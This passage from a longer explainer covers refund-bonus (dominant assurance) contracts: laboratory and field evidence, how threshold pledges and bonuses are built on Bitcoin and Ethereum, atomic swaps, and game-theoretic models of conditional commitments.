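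The contributors gained much more than the organiser. After subtracting the cost of bonuses, the average campaign was worth 190 with an early bonus and 140 without one. This strengthens the case for someone other than the organiser to fund the bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest a patron, like the donors who now offer matching grants. A government could also fund it, and would pay only if a campaign failed. They warn that frequent failures could still leave the organiser with a deficit.

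Cason and colleagues also tested other bonuses, with 90 campaigns for each. With an early bonus of 10% instead of 20%, 49% of campaigns succeeded. With a fixed bonus for pledging at least 30, 50% succeeded when the bonus was 3 and 63% when it was 6. Larger bonuses tended to work better, although in theory any bonus on all pledges removes the equilibria with no chance of success. The example with three people who randomise has the same pattern.

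### Bonuses as a signal of quality

Every project in the 2021 experiment was worth funding, but real backers often can't tell whether a project is good, and the person running it usually knows more than they do. A bonus might also help backers judge a project, because promising one is cheaper for someone who expects the campaign to succeed.

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, tested this with 168 students. In each round, two students acted as entrepreneurs with one project each, and two acted as investors. A project went ahead only if both investors put in $1. A good project then returned $3 to each investor, and a bad one returned nothing. A safe alternative returned $1.50. Investors in a bad project had a one-in-four chance of a warning. Without a warning, a project was equally likely to be good or bad, so the safe alternative was better on average.

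An entrepreneur earned $2 from a funded project whether it was good or bad. After learning which it was, the entrepreneur could promise a $1 bonus to anyone who turned out to be the only investor.

A bonus can't be a perfect signal that a project is good. If only good projects carried bonuses, investors would back every project that had one, and entrepreneurs with bad projects would start offering them too. In the equilibrium with investment, all good projects and 56% of bad ones carry a bonus. In the experiment, entrepreneurs offered one for 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones.

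A comparison group played the same game, but the computer assigned bonuses at random, so bonuses were unrelated to project quality. Good projects won funding 46% of the time when entrepreneurs chose whether to offer a bonus, and 18% of the time when the computer chose. For bad projects, the rate was about 13% in both groups.

The bonus itself was part of the attraction. Among investors who had received no warning, 79% backed a project when the entrepreneur had chosen to offer a bonus. When the bonus was assigned at random, 59% still did, although they would have earned more from the safe alternative. A bonus also did not guarantee quality, and bad projects whose entrepreneurs offered one won funding 31% of the time.

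Entrepreneurs with good projects also made the mistake of not offering a bonus 30% of the time, even though they earned an average of $2.39 when they offered one and $1.65 when they didn't.

### Owners who hold out

The same contract can help a buyer who needs several owners to sell, such as a developer assembling a site from adjoining plots. The buyer offers to buy only if enough owners agree. An owner who refuses may do better than those who sell, just as a person who doesn't pledge gets the dike for free, so each owner would like the others to agree first.

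In 2026 Tabarrok, Cason and Zubrickas published an experiment on this problem, which Tabarrok summarised in *Breaking Ground* on his blog, Marginal Revolution. Owners who agreed to sell received a bonus if too few others did. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had increased agreements to sell by 35%, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often. Completed deals could increase more than agreements because no sale goes through until enough owners agree.

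As in the threshold game, the bonus removes the equilibria in which the deal fails, but the owners must still settle which of them will hold out. The experimenters compared their game to a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants somebody to volunteer but would prefer that someone else do it.

### Outside the laboratory

Few people have tried refund bonuses with real projects. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* (2023), an essay by someone who wanted to build a website for such contracts, lists four attempts. One raised $300 from 20 people for the Center for Election Science, with the last three pledges arriving in the final half hour. Another sought ten pledges of $25 for a book review and got nine. A third sought $700 for house dinners and failed after its payment links did not work for the first few days. The fourth missed its target of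 2,500 units of play money for a new website feature, but the feature appeared anyway.

The essay's author then asked readers for $629, enough for a month's work on the website, and offered a refund bonus. The campaign succeeded, and the site opened in November 2023.

These attempts are too few and too small to show whether the bonus made a difference. Nobody ran the same campaigns without one, and the people who pledged may have been unusually interested in the idea. Liu and colleagues ran a pilot field experiment, asking people to help pay a farmer to delay mowing a ten-acre hayfield so that birds called bobolinks could nest there. The effect of the bonus was in the expected direction, but they considered their sample too small for firm conclusions.

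The essay describes some problems that the laboratory experiments largely avoid. Potential backers have to hear about a project, and the organiser has to guess what it is worth to them. An offer to pay people if a project fails can also look suspicious. The most popular comment on the house dinners was that the contract was a scam, and the next was a question about whether it was legal.

Speculators may pledge to a struggling campaign just to collect the bonus. According to the essay, this is useful if the running total is public, because their pledges bring the campaign closer to its target. But a speculator who can judge which campaigns will fail narrowly would cost the organiser money without helping anyone. There is some reason to expect narrow failures, because students in the 2021 experiment waited in the last seconds, although they, unlike these speculators, wanted the project.

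Cason and colleagues ask why entrepreneurs don't use refund bonuses if the bonuses are profitable. One possible reason is that an entrepreneur may have little cash and be unwilling to risk it before earning revenue. They find this only partly convincing, since businesses routinely pay rent and wages before they have anything to sell. They suspect that the main obstacle is unfamiliarity, though they accept that, as academics, they may be missing something practitioners know. Their examples of real use are the website from the essay and Próspera, a private city in Honduras that has funded local public goods with refund bonuses.

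In August 2026, Tabarrok introduced a guide to the mechanism in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*. He wrote that refund bonuses work, citing his laboratory experiments with Cason and Zubrickas.

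## Writing threshold pledges in Bitcoin and Ethereum

Kickstarter's backers rely on a company to charge their cards only if a project reaches its goal. A blockchain can enforce that condition without the company. It is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain, and they reject any transaction that breaks the rules. Bitcoin supports little more than conditional payments, so a pledge there is a payment that stays invalid until enough others join it, whereas Ethereum runs general-purpose programs, so a pledge is a deposit that a program holds.

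### Pledging with an invalid payment

A Bitcoin transaction has inputs, which are coins from earlier transactions, and outputs, which set how much goes to whom. The owner of each input has to sign. The outputs cannot total more than the inputs, and the *miner* who adds the transaction to the blockchain keeps any remainder.

In *Contract*, a page on the Bitcoin Wiki, the software developer Mike Hearn used this rule to build an assurance contract. Suppose an organiser needs 1,000 bitcoins (BTC) and Alice wants to pledge 5. She writes a transaction with one input, a coin of exactly 5 BTC, and one output, which pays 1,000 BTC to the organiser's address. She signs it and sends it to the organiser's server. The network would reject this transaction on its own because it pays out 995 BTC more than it takes in. Once the server has pledges worth 1,000 BTC, it merges them into one valid transaction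 with all the pledgers' inputs and a single output of 1,000 BTC.

The merger works because Alice can choose what her signature covers, by attaching flags to it.

| Flags | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| SIGHASH_ALL | Fixes all of them | Fixes all of them |
| SIGHASH_ALL with ANYONECANPAY | Fixes only the signer's own; anyone can add more | Fixes all of them |

With SIGHASH_ALL alone, the pledgers would need a complete list of inputs before any of them could sign, and one person who then refused to sign would hold up the rest. With both flags, the organiser can add Bob's 20 BTC to Alice's 5 without asking her to sign again. Her signature is valid only for a transaction that pays 1,000 BTC to the address she signed for, so it becomes invalid if the organiser lowers the output to 25 BTC or changes the address.

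Alice's money stays in her wallet until the merger, so nobody needs to refund it. This also means she is not fully committed, because she can withdraw by spending the coin on something else. If she forgets to withdraw, the organiser could still use her pledge years later, because it has no deadline.

Hearn built this scheme into an application called Lighthouse, which opened to the public in January 2015. According to CoinDesk, a campaign for the health charity Medic Mobile raised its target of 3.5 BTC within 24 hours. Castilhos (2015), in *Where does the minimum pledge size comes from?*, described another project that had attracted only 12 pledges worth 1.87 BTC towards a goal of 31 BTC. Castilhos also quoted Lighthouse's explanation that a project could accept at most 684 pledges because they all had to fit into one 100-kilobyte transaction. A campaign for $10,000 would therefore need pledges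 averaging at least about $15.

Flipstarter uses the same kind of pledge on Bitcoin Cash, a currency that split from Bitcoin in 2017. The registry *Flipstarters on Bitcoin Cash* lists 134 funded projects, which received 15,545.84 coins, an average of about 116 each. It doesn't give the number of failures, so the success rate is unknown. FEX's *DonationCash*, which announces a newer fundraising site, credits Flipstarter with helping almost all of the currency's major projects.

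### Adding a bonus in Bitcoin

A refund bonus is harder to write in Bitcoin, because the organiser has to set the money aside before anyone pledges. Otherwise, pledgers would have only a promise. The Bitcoin Wiki's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* describes one way to do it. Suppose a vendor needs 10 BTC from each of ten people and offers each a bonus of 1 BTC if fewer than ten join. The vendor and each contributor prepare three transactions:

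1. The deposit combines 10 BTC from the contributor with 1 BTC from the vendor. Nobody can move the resulting 11 BTC unless both sign.
2. The pledge, which the contributor signs in the way Alice did, spends these 11 BTC. Its output is 110 BTC, payable to three arbitrators, so it is invalid until all ten pledges come together.
3. The refund, which the vendor signs, pays the 11 BTC to the contributor. It carries a time lock, so the network will not accept it before the campaign's deadline.

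They exchange the signed pledge and refund before signing and broadcasting the deposit. If ten people join in time, the vendor adds the missing signatures and merges the pledges, and 110 BTC goes to the arbitrators. If only nine join, each waits for the deadline and takes 11 BTC, and the vendor loses 9 BTC. Contributors are more firmly bound than Alice was, because they can't spend the deposit elsewhere.

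The scheme calls for outputs that need several signatures, time locks, and the ability to replace a pending transaction with a newer version. Bitcoin did not support all of these when the scheme was proposed. Outputs with several signatures came into ordinary use in 2012. Hearn reports that developers disabled replacement in 2010 because attackers could use it to flood the network, and from about 2013 the network also stopped passing on time-locked transactions before their locks expired. The scheme can still work despite these two changes, because a contributor can keep the refund on their own computer until the deadline, and the merged payment doesn't have to replace the refund if it spends the money first.

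A more serious obstacle was that a transaction's identifier used to depend on its signatures. The refund has to refer to the deposit by its identifier, but the parties write the refund before they sign the deposit. In 2017, the Segregated Witness upgrade removed signatures from the identifier, so the parties can now know the deposit's identifier before they sign it. An earlier upgrade, in December 2015, made the refund simpler by letting an output carry its own time lock. The deposit can now require both parties' signatures before the deadline and accept the contributor's alone afterwards.

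### An escrow on Ethereum

On Ethereum, one program can hold the money, track the total and enforce the deadline. In the following pseudocode, "payment" is the money sent with a call to the program, and "rate" is the bonus as a share of the pledge.

```
open(goal, deadline, rate):        # the organiser calls this once
    pool = payment
    require pool >= rate * goal

pledge():
    require now < deadline
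    pledged[caller] += payment
    total += payment

claim():                           # organiser only, once
    require now >= deadline and total >= goal
    send total + pool to organiser

refund():
    require now >= deadline and total < goal
    amount = pledged[caller]
    pledged[caller] = 0
    send amount * (1 + rate) to caller

recover():                         # organiser only, once
    require now >= deadline and total < goal
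    send pool - rate * total to organiser
```

If the goal is 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) and the bonus rate is 10%, the organiser deposits 10 ether at the start. If pledges stop at 90 ether, the pledgers can collect 99 between them, and the organiser recovers the remaining 1. The *refund* code must set the caller's balance to zero before it sends any money, because the caller may itself be a program that calls *refund* again while the first call is still running.

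The size of the organiser's stake also matters. The programmer cmditch (2019) posted a short contract of this kind on GitHub, which pays bonuses only until the organiser's stake runs out. If the organiser had staked 5 ether in the example, the first 50 ether of pledges would use it up. Later pledgers would get no bonus if the campaign failed, so pledges could stall between 50 and 100 ether. A commenter also noticed that the code seemed to have no way to return the stake to the organiser.

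Unlike Hearn's scheme, the escrow makes pledges binding, enforces a deadline and can take more than 684 pledges. Anyone can check the total without trusting the organiser's server. If pledges exceed the goal, the organiser receives the excess, which in Bitcoin would go to a miner. But the escrow ties up pledgers' money until the deadline. Ethereum programs run only when somebody calls them, so pledgers have to collect their own refunds, and each call costs a fee.

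Geyser's *Introducing All-or-Nothing Crowdfunding on Bitcoin* announced an escrow without a bonus on Rootstock, a blockchain linked to Bitcoin that runs Ethereum-style programs. Campaigns last up to 60 days. Geyser's funding proposal gives successful creators 30 days to claim the money, after which contributors can take it back. The service went live in January 2026, and Rootstock reported the next month that one project had reached its goal. Geyser expects about half of its projects to succeed.

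An escrow protects pledgers only if nobody can override it. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company, audited the contracts of Oak Network, which include an all-or-nothing escrow. The platform's administrators can pause or cancel a campaign's treasury, and whoever controls upgrades can change how the contracts handle money. The auditors found 64 issues, including one that let administrators cancel a different type of treasury, disable refunds and take the remaining money. The developers have fixed that flaw, but users still have to trust the administrators.

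### When the recipient fills the gap

The theory assumes that pledgers want the project, but the code checks only the total pledged. An organiser who has raised 90 of 100 ether can pledge the missing 10 from another account, claim the full 100 and make a net gain of 90. Cmditch's contract blocks pledges from the organiser's address, but anyone can create a second address in seconds.

The Oak Network audit found that someone might name the treasury itself as the backer, which would raise the recorded total without bringing in any money. The absence of an unrelated feature happened to block this, but the auditors considered that a weak safeguard, and the developers added a check.

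Topping up doesn't harm the pledgers if the organiser goes on to deliver the project, because they pay what they agreed to pay and the organiser covers the rest. But it defeats the purpose when the money itself is the public good. Hearn had suggested that Bitcoin's users could pledge towards a reward for miners, to keep the network secure once its built-in rewards have shrunk. Nolan (2015) showed in *Assurance contracts to fund the network with OP_CHECKLOCKTIMEVERIFY* how a miner could exploit this. Suppose users want to offer 50 BTC to whoever mines block 1,000,000, but have pledged only 10. A miner can add 40 BTC, complete the transaction and include it in the block they are trying to mine. If they win, they collect all 50 BTC, a gain of 10. If they lose, nobody else normally sees the transaction. The other miners never have a chance at the 50 BTC, so the pledges don't draw more computing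 power to the network.

Nolan's solution was to complete the transaction well in advance and put a time lock on the 50 BTC, so that nobody could spend it before block 1,000,000. A miner who added 40 BTC would then probably be giving it to a competitor. This works because nobody knows in advance who will receive the money, so a time lock doesn't help in an ordinary campaign, where the recipient is known.

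In August 2015 a post in Lighthouse's discussion group, *Thoughts on the SIGHASH_ANYONECANPAY protocol and a proposed alternative BIP70 protocol*, argued that the possibility of topping up made the scheme pointless. Contributors had to trust the project's owner anyway, it argued, since someone willing to run off with part of the money would also run off with all of it. This is right about dishonest owners, but the threshold still protects contributors from an honest owner who would otherwise start work with too little money.

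Topping up causes more trouble when contributors receive a bonus if the campaign fails. According to the Bitcoin Wiki, a vendor near the deadline may do better to fill the remaining places than to let the campaign fail. Suppose the vendor in the earlier example can produce the good for 80 BTC. With eight contributors, failure costs the vendor 8 BTC in bonuses, while filling the last two places and delivering the good breaks even. With seven, failure costs 7 BTC and filling the gap costs 10 BTC. The true threshold is therefore eight, although the contract states ten. If people who don't pay can still enjoy the good, someone who expects the other nine to join does better to stay out, because the vendor would fill the last place. Pledging is therefore no longer dominant.

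A bonus also becomes a weaker signal of quality, because an organiser with a worthless project can offer one, attract some pledges, and avoid paying it by contributing the rest of the threshold amount.

*Piecely* (Johndebord 2026), a marketplace for digital content, tries to prevent this by letting backers withdraw at any time before the deadline. Backers who see a suspicious pledge can withdraw and leave the creator short of the target. The creator must then either fund the whole amount, which releases the content, or risk having to pay the bonus. This deters early top-ups, but a creator who waits until the last seconds leaves backers no time to react. Allowing withdrawals also makes pledges less binding, because someone who wants only the bonus can pledge early and leave if the campaign looks likely to succeed.

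Piecely was new in April 2026, and its maker reported no results for funded projects. *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a guide from Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, suggests funding the bonus pool from sponsors or shared treasuries. Its examples are all hypothetical, such as a $50,000 community network with a 5% bonus.

### Checking delivery

An escrow can confirm that 100 ether has arrived, but somebody outside the blockchain has to judge whether a dike has been built. In the Bitcoin scheme with a bonus, two of the three arbitrators must agree before the vendor gets the 110 BTC. That sum includes the vendor's own bond of 10 BTC, which the vendor forfeits by failing to deliver. But any two arbitrators could also agree to keep the money for themselves.

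Hearn describes a safer arrangement for a sale between two people. The buyer, the merchant and a mediator each have a key, and any two of the keys can release the payment. The mediator steps in only if the sale goes wrong, and can side with one party but never take the money alone. This arrangement is more awkward with hundreds of contributors, because somebody would have to hold the buyer's key for all of them.

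When a condition depends on a fact that a computer can look up, the parties can use an *oracle*, a server that signs a transaction if the condition is true. In Hearn's example, a grandfather leaves money to his grandson, and an oracle signs after confirming the grandfather's death. The parties can reduce the risk of a dishonest oracle by requiring signatures from several independent ones.

Some goods need less judgement. If the good is the answer to a computation, such as a file that passes a specified test, Hearn points to a protocol by Gregory Maxwell that exchanges payment for a correct answer without a third party. Creators on Piecely upload their content encrypted before anyone pays, so they can't take the money without producing anything, but the content may still be bad. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), a prototype for groups that maintain software together, attaches each funding campaign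 to a solution that a developer has already submitted. Contributors can inspect the work before contributing, but the developer has to do it without knowing whether anyone will pay.

### Rewarding early pledges

People have a reason to wait when everyone can watch the pledge total. If a refund bonus depends only on the size of the pledge, it is the same on the last day as on the first, so everyone may wait for the deadline and then rush to pledge at once. In *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding*, Damle, Moti and colleagues (2018) studied campaigns on a blockchain and proved that a bonus avoids this rush if it rises with the amount pledged and falls the later the pledge comes.

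Their preferred rule divides a fixed pool *B* among the pledgers if the campaign fails. The *i*-th person to pledge, who pledges *x*, receives

*B* × (*x* + *a*/*γ*^(*i*−1)) / (*C* + *K*),

where *C* is the total pledged, the organiser chooses *a* and *γ* (which is above 1), and *K* = *aγ*/(*γ* − 1) keeps the payments within the pool. Suppose the pool is 10 ether, *a* is 10 and *γ* is 2, which makes *K* 20. If eight people pledge 10 ether each towards a goal of 100, the first receives a bonus of 2, the second 1.5 and the eighth about 1. For the project to succeed in equilibrium, the pool must not exceed the project's net value, the same limit that Cason and Zubrickas found for a proportional bonus.

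Damle and colleagues wanted a rule that would be cheap to run on Ethereum, which charges for computation in units called gas. They estimated that their rule would use 21 units per pledger, against at least 407 for an earlier rule based on a prediction market. These estimates are a poor guide to real costs because they count only the arithmetic, while Ethereum charges a base of 21,000 units for every transaction. Also, 365 of the 407 units are for an operation called LOG, which on Ethereum records an event and does not calculate a logarithm.

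They also simulated campaigns with 25 players who learned by trial and error. With a moderate pool, their rule funded about as many projects as the earlier one, but the projects were worth 5 to 20 times their cost on average, compared with about twice in the 2021 experiment by Cason and colleagues. A later paper, *Analyzing Crowdfunding of Public Projects Under Dynamic Beliefs* (2024), notes that longer campaigns are less likely to succeed, and attributes this to people changing their minds about a project's chances as they watch the campaign.

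A bonus for pledging early also gives people a reason to use several accounts. If the first pledger in the example splits 10 ether into ten pledges of 1 and makes them all before anyone else pledges, the bonus rises from 2 to almost 3. A fixed bonus for each pledge above a minimum has the same weakness. The simple percentage in the pseudocode avoids it because ten pledges of 1 ether earn the same total bonus as one pledge of 10.

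If the threshold is a number of people instead of a sum of money, one person using several accounts can defeat the contract. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) proposes a petition that publishes its signatures only after enough people have signed. The petition needs a way to verify that each eligible person signs only once. An existing prototype does this by accepting signatures only from users whose identity somebody has already checked, which brings back a trusted party.

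### Swapping coins across two blockchains

The smallest threshold contract has two parties, like the two neighbours. If Alice wants to exchange guilders for Bob's florins and both currencies are on one blockchain, a single program can collect both sums and swap them. If they are on different blockchains, neither program can check what happened on the other. Nolan proposed a solution, now called an *atomic swap*, in which a secret number connects the two payments. *Failure is (literally) an Option* (2021) sets out the steps, here with time limits of 24 and 48 hours:

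1. Alice picks a secret number and publishes its *hash*, a code that anyone can compute from the number but nobody can turn back into it.
2. Alice locks her guilders in a contract. Bob can take them by presenting the secret within 48 hours, and otherwise they return to her.
3. Bob checks this and locks his florins. Alice can take them by presenting the secret within 24 hours, and otherwise they return to him.
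4. Alice presents the secret and takes the florins, which makes the secret public.
5. Bob copies the secret and takes the guilders.

Alice has to lock her guilders first because she alone knows the secret. If Bob locked his florins first, she could take them and give nothing in return. The time limit on Bob's florins has to be shorter than the one on Alice's guilders, because otherwise she could take the florins at the last minute and leave him no time to take the guilders. If Alice takes the florins and Bob doesn't take the guilders within the 48-hour limit, he loses both sums.

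If both players stay alert, the swap either completes in full or doesn't happen at all. In the example of the two caps, each player gets 2 if it completes and 0 if it doesn't, so neither can end up with −1.

But Alice can still choose whether to complete the swap after Bob has locked his florins. If florins rise in value during the next 24 hours, she completes it. If they fall, she lets the time run out and keeps her guilders. Mazumdar (2022), in *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps*, compares this to a call option, the right to buy something later at a price fixed now. In ordinary finance Alice would pay for that right, but here Bob gives it to her for free and can't use his florins in the meantime.

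Bob can also walk away, during a shorter period after Alice has locked her guilders and before he locks his florins. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs* (2020) models both decisions and calculates the chance that a swap goes through. That chance depends on the agreed rate, how much prices fluctuate, and how much each side values completing the deal.

Shorter time limits make Alice's option less valuable, but both sides need enough time to get their transactions onto the blockchains. Mazumdar's alternative protocol lets a party who no longer wants the deal cancel it, so the other side's money does not stay locked until the time limit. *Atomic Swaptions* (2018) instead makes Alice pay for the option. A first swap pays Bob a fee and, in the same step, sets up a second swap that Alice can complete at any time in the following months. *Transferable Cross-Chain Options*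 (2022) also lets her sell that right to someone else.

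## Commitment games and the problem of circular conditions

A threshold contract checks deposits, which people make before the program decides anything. Commitments about actions are harder to write if each party's action depends on the other's. Suppose Rose and Bill, who want to swap caps, each commit to doing whatever the other does. They satisfy these commitments if both hand over their caps, but also if both keep them. If Rose instead commits to matching Bill while Bill commits to doing the opposite of what Rose does, no outcome satisfies both commitments. If she hands over her cap, he must keep his, which means she must keep hers. If she keeps it, he must hand his over, which means she must hand hers over too.

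Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each price would have to be $50 lower than the other.

If two players can each cooperate or defect, each can choose from four rules: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player, or do the opposite. That makes 16 pairs of rules. In 12 of them, at least one player's rule ignores the other player, and the pair leads to exactly one outcome. Two matchers have two consistent outcomes, and so do two players who each do the opposite. The remaining two pairs, in which one player matches and the other does the opposite, have no consistent outcome.

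One solution is to decide in advance what happens when the players' conditions are consistent with several outcomes or none. Bastianello and Ismail assume that players get a consistent outcome if it is the only one, or if everybody likes it at least as much as any other consistent outcome. Otherwise, everyone gets the worst payoff in the game. Two players who each commit to matching the other then cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another rule.

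But someone has to impose that worst payoff. In the caps example it is −1, and no combination of actions gives both players −1. The assumption also means that with four or more players, any outcome can be an equilibrium, even one that gives some players less than they could have guaranteed themselves without commitments. The players can choose rules that leave no consistent outcome if any one of them switches, so that everyone then gets the worst payoff.

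### Howard's metagames

Nigel Howard, who began the study of conditional commitments in a 1971 book, avoided circular conditions by building the players' rules in levels. Ille (2013) describes the construction in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*. It starts with a game in which Rose and Bill each have two actions, and replaces Bill's actions with rules that give a response to each of Rose's. In the resulting *metagame*, Bill chooses one of four rules while Rose still chooses an action. The next step replaces Rose's actions with rules that give a response to each of Bill's four rules. This can continue forever, but every rule refers only to the level below, so the players' rules always lead to a definite pair of actions.

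In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first metagame doesn't make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. If Bill matches, Rose's best response is to cooperate, but once she cooperates he would rather defect. In the second, Rose can adopt the rule "cooperate if Bill's rule is to match, and otherwise defect". Bill then gets 2 by matching, 0 by always defecting and −1 from either of his other rules, so he matches. Against a matcher, Rose gets 2 if she cooperates and 0 if she defects. Neither can gain by changing rules, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames* (Howard, 1976) presented a solution of this kind as a description of behaviour, not as a recommendation.

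The number of rules grows quickly, from four for Bill at the first level to 16 for Rose at the second and more than four billion for Bill at the third. A theorem of Howard's makes it unnecessary to search through them. In Ille's account, an outcome is stable for a player at some level unless that player has an action that guarantees something better, whatever the others do. Mutual cooperation is stable for both players because neither can guarantee more than 2. An outcome in which only Rose hands over her cap is not stable for her, because she gets −1 and could guarantee herself 0 by keeping the cap.

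Howard's rules need something to enforce them. If Bill's rule is only an intention, Rose can't see it, and she does better by defecting if she expects him to cooperate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model has had few applications because it was so complex.

### Devices that respond to devices

In their model, Kalai and colleagues removed the circularity by making each player's commitment depend on which commitment the other player has chosen, rather than on the action that results from it.

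Each player has a set of *commitment devices*. Every device has a *response function*, which gives one action for each device the other player might choose. The two sets of devices and their response functions make up a *device space*. It works like a table with Rose's devices as the rows, Bill's as the columns, and one action for each player in every cell. The table can be filled in any way, so long as each cell has exactly one pair of actions, and every pair of devices therefore has exactly one outcome.

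In the *commitment game*, Rose chooses a row and Bill a column at the same time, and they receive the payoffs for that cell's actions in the original game. The shops' advertisements fit this model if "any competitor's price" means the price printed in the competitor's advertisement. Both shops print $500, so both sell at $450.

A device space is *voluntary* if players can decline to commit. For each action a player has in the original game, it must contain a neutral device that takes that action whatever the other player chooses. The other player's devices must respond in the same way to all of these neutral devices, so Bill's device can respond to the fact that Rose has declined to commit, but not to the action she will take. This guarantees Rose at least her minmax payoff in any equilibrium, because she can always decline and choose the best action against Bill's response.

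Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, uses the term for a different kind of game, in which players first give up some of their options and then play the game that remains. These commitments are unconditional, so they don't help in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but Renou shows that they can lead to efficient outcomes when players repeat the game a finite number of times.

### Hiring a lawyer

Kalai and colleagues illustrate their model with a divorce. Each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know one another's types. A spouse who doesn't hire a lawyer counts as using a neutral device.

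With the payoffs from the example of the caps, one spouse gets:

| | Other hires flexible lawyer | Other hires tough lawyer | Other has no lawyer, cooperates | Other has no lawyer, is aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Tough lawyer | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No lawyer, cooperates | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| No lawyer, is aggressive | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer gives the highest payoff in the first column and at least ties for the highest in the others, so it is weakly dominant. If both spouses hire one, they both cooperate and get 2. A spouse who switched to a tough lawyer would make the other side's lawyer aggressive too, and would get 0.

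A flexible lawyer is aggressive towards any spouse who has no lawyer, even a cooperative one, because the lawyer can't tell cooperative spouses from aggressive ones. If flexible lawyers cooperated with both, a spouse could dismiss their own lawyer, be aggressive and get a payoff of 3.

Both spouses choosing tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, and each spouse then gets 0. As with the neighbours' papers, this is an equilibrium only because each side is indifferent.

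### The commitment folk theorem

The divorce has a simple solution because one pair of actions gives both spouses more than their minmax payoff. Some games have no such pair. In this game from Kalai and colleagues, Rose's payoff comes first:

| | Bill fights | Bill relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| Rose fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Rose relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is strictly dominant, and the minmax payoff is 2. No cell of the payoff table gives both players more than 2. If each player independently fights with the same probability, the best choice is 5/8, which gives each 3.125 on average. If they instead toss a coin to decide who fights and who relinquishes, each gets 5 on average.

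If the players repeated the game, they could take turns. In a single game, a coin toss isn't enough, because the loser would still rather fight. The players need a toss that neither can rig and a commitment that binds the loser.

A *joint plan*, which game theorists call a correlated strategy, assigns a probability to each combination of actions. Kalai and colleagues prove that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a single voluntary device space in which every joint plan that gives both players at least their minmax payoffs on average can be the outcome of an equilibrium. In the fighting game, these plans include the coin toss and lopsided plans that give one player 8 and the other 2.

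In the proof, each device has three parts:

1. a joint plan, or a blank
2. a number between 0 and 1
3. a fallback action.

If both devices name the same plan, the players carry it out. To choose the combination of actions, they add their two numbers and keep the fractional part. The plan divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment for each combination, and each segment's length equals that combination's probability. The players use the combination whose segment contains the result. For the coin toss, Rose fights and Bill relinquishes if the result is 0.5 or less, and they do the reverse if it is more. If Rose chooses 0.7 and Bill chooses 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, so Rose fights and Bill relinquishes.

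If the plans differ, or if either player leaves the plan blank, both players take their fallback actions.

Adding the numbers in this way is called a *jointly controlled lottery*. The numbers from 0 to 1 can be arranged around a clock face. If Bill picks his at random, with every number equally likely, Rose's number only moves the hand forward by a fixed amount, so the result is still equally likely to land anywhere. The same holds if Rose picks at random and Bill doesn't. Neither can change the odds, and they don't need an outsider to toss the coin.

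In the equilibrium, both players name the plan they want, choose their numbers at random, and choose the fallback that holds the other player to the minmax payoff. Rose can't gain by changing any of these choices. A different number doesn't change the odds, and a different fallback has no effect because the players don't use their fallbacks when the plans match. If she names a different plan or leaves it blank, Bill fights and she gets at most 2, while the coin toss would have given her 5 on average. Bill can't gain by changing his choices either. The argument works for any plan that gives both players at least their minmax payoffs. The device space is voluntary because a player who leaves the plan blank just takes the fallback action.

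Punishment is harder when it has to be unpredictable. In a variant of the fighting game, each player chooses one of two fighting styles. The copier gets 3 if the styles match and 1 if they differ, and the trendsetter gets the reverse. Each can hold the other to an average of 2 only by choosing a style at random. Devices can't randomise in this model, so the players must pick their fallbacks at random when they choose their devices. But if the copier's device could respond to the trendsetter's fallback, the copier would match it every time and get 3, so a joint plan that gave the copier only 2.5 would fail.

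Kalai and colleagues avoid this by leaving such devices out of their device space. This is enough to prove the theorem, because they only need to show that a suitable space exists. Parties whose commitments are fully readable programs would have to hide their fallbacks or randomise later.

The lottery could also be part of an ordinary contract. In another example, two parents each want custody of a child. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the other gets 2. Otherwise, both get 0. They sign a contract under which each submits a 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, the first parent gets custody, and if they differ, the second does. A parent who picks at random gets 2.5 on average, whatever the other submits.

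The parents could do this without envelopes. Each could openly submit a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. With today's methods, nobody else could feasibly work out how many prime factors it has, but the parent who constructed it can reveal them later. The contract would also have to specify what happens if a parent who is about to lose refuses to reveal the factors.

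### Finite sets of devices and larger groups

The device space in the proof is infinite, because the probabilities in a joint plan can take any value. Kalai and colleagues show that a finite space can approximate its results as closely as the players like, by restricting the probabilities to multiples of 1/*n*. The coin toss needs only multiples of 1/2. Each player in the fighting game then has 44 devices, one for each combination of a plan (ten possible plans or a blank), one of two numbers and one of two fallbacks. Allowing any whole percentage increases this to about 35 million. Nobody would have to list them all, because a program can quickly compute the response to any pair.

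In most games, a finite device space can't produce every payoff exactly. In the fighting game, for example, the plans that give the players a total of 10 range from 2 for Rose and 8 for Bill to 8 for Rose and 2 for Bill. To average 10, an equilibrium must always lead to one player fighting and the other relinquishing, since any other outcome would lower the total. Among the devices used in that equilibrium, one player's gain is therefore always the other's loss, and in games like that, a given player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. A finite device space contains only finitely many combinations of devices, so it can produce only finitely many of the infinitely many ways to divide the 10.

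The exceptions, at least when the payoffs are rational numbers, are games in which the possible payoffs above the minmax form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. In these games, one player's payoff does not limit the other's.

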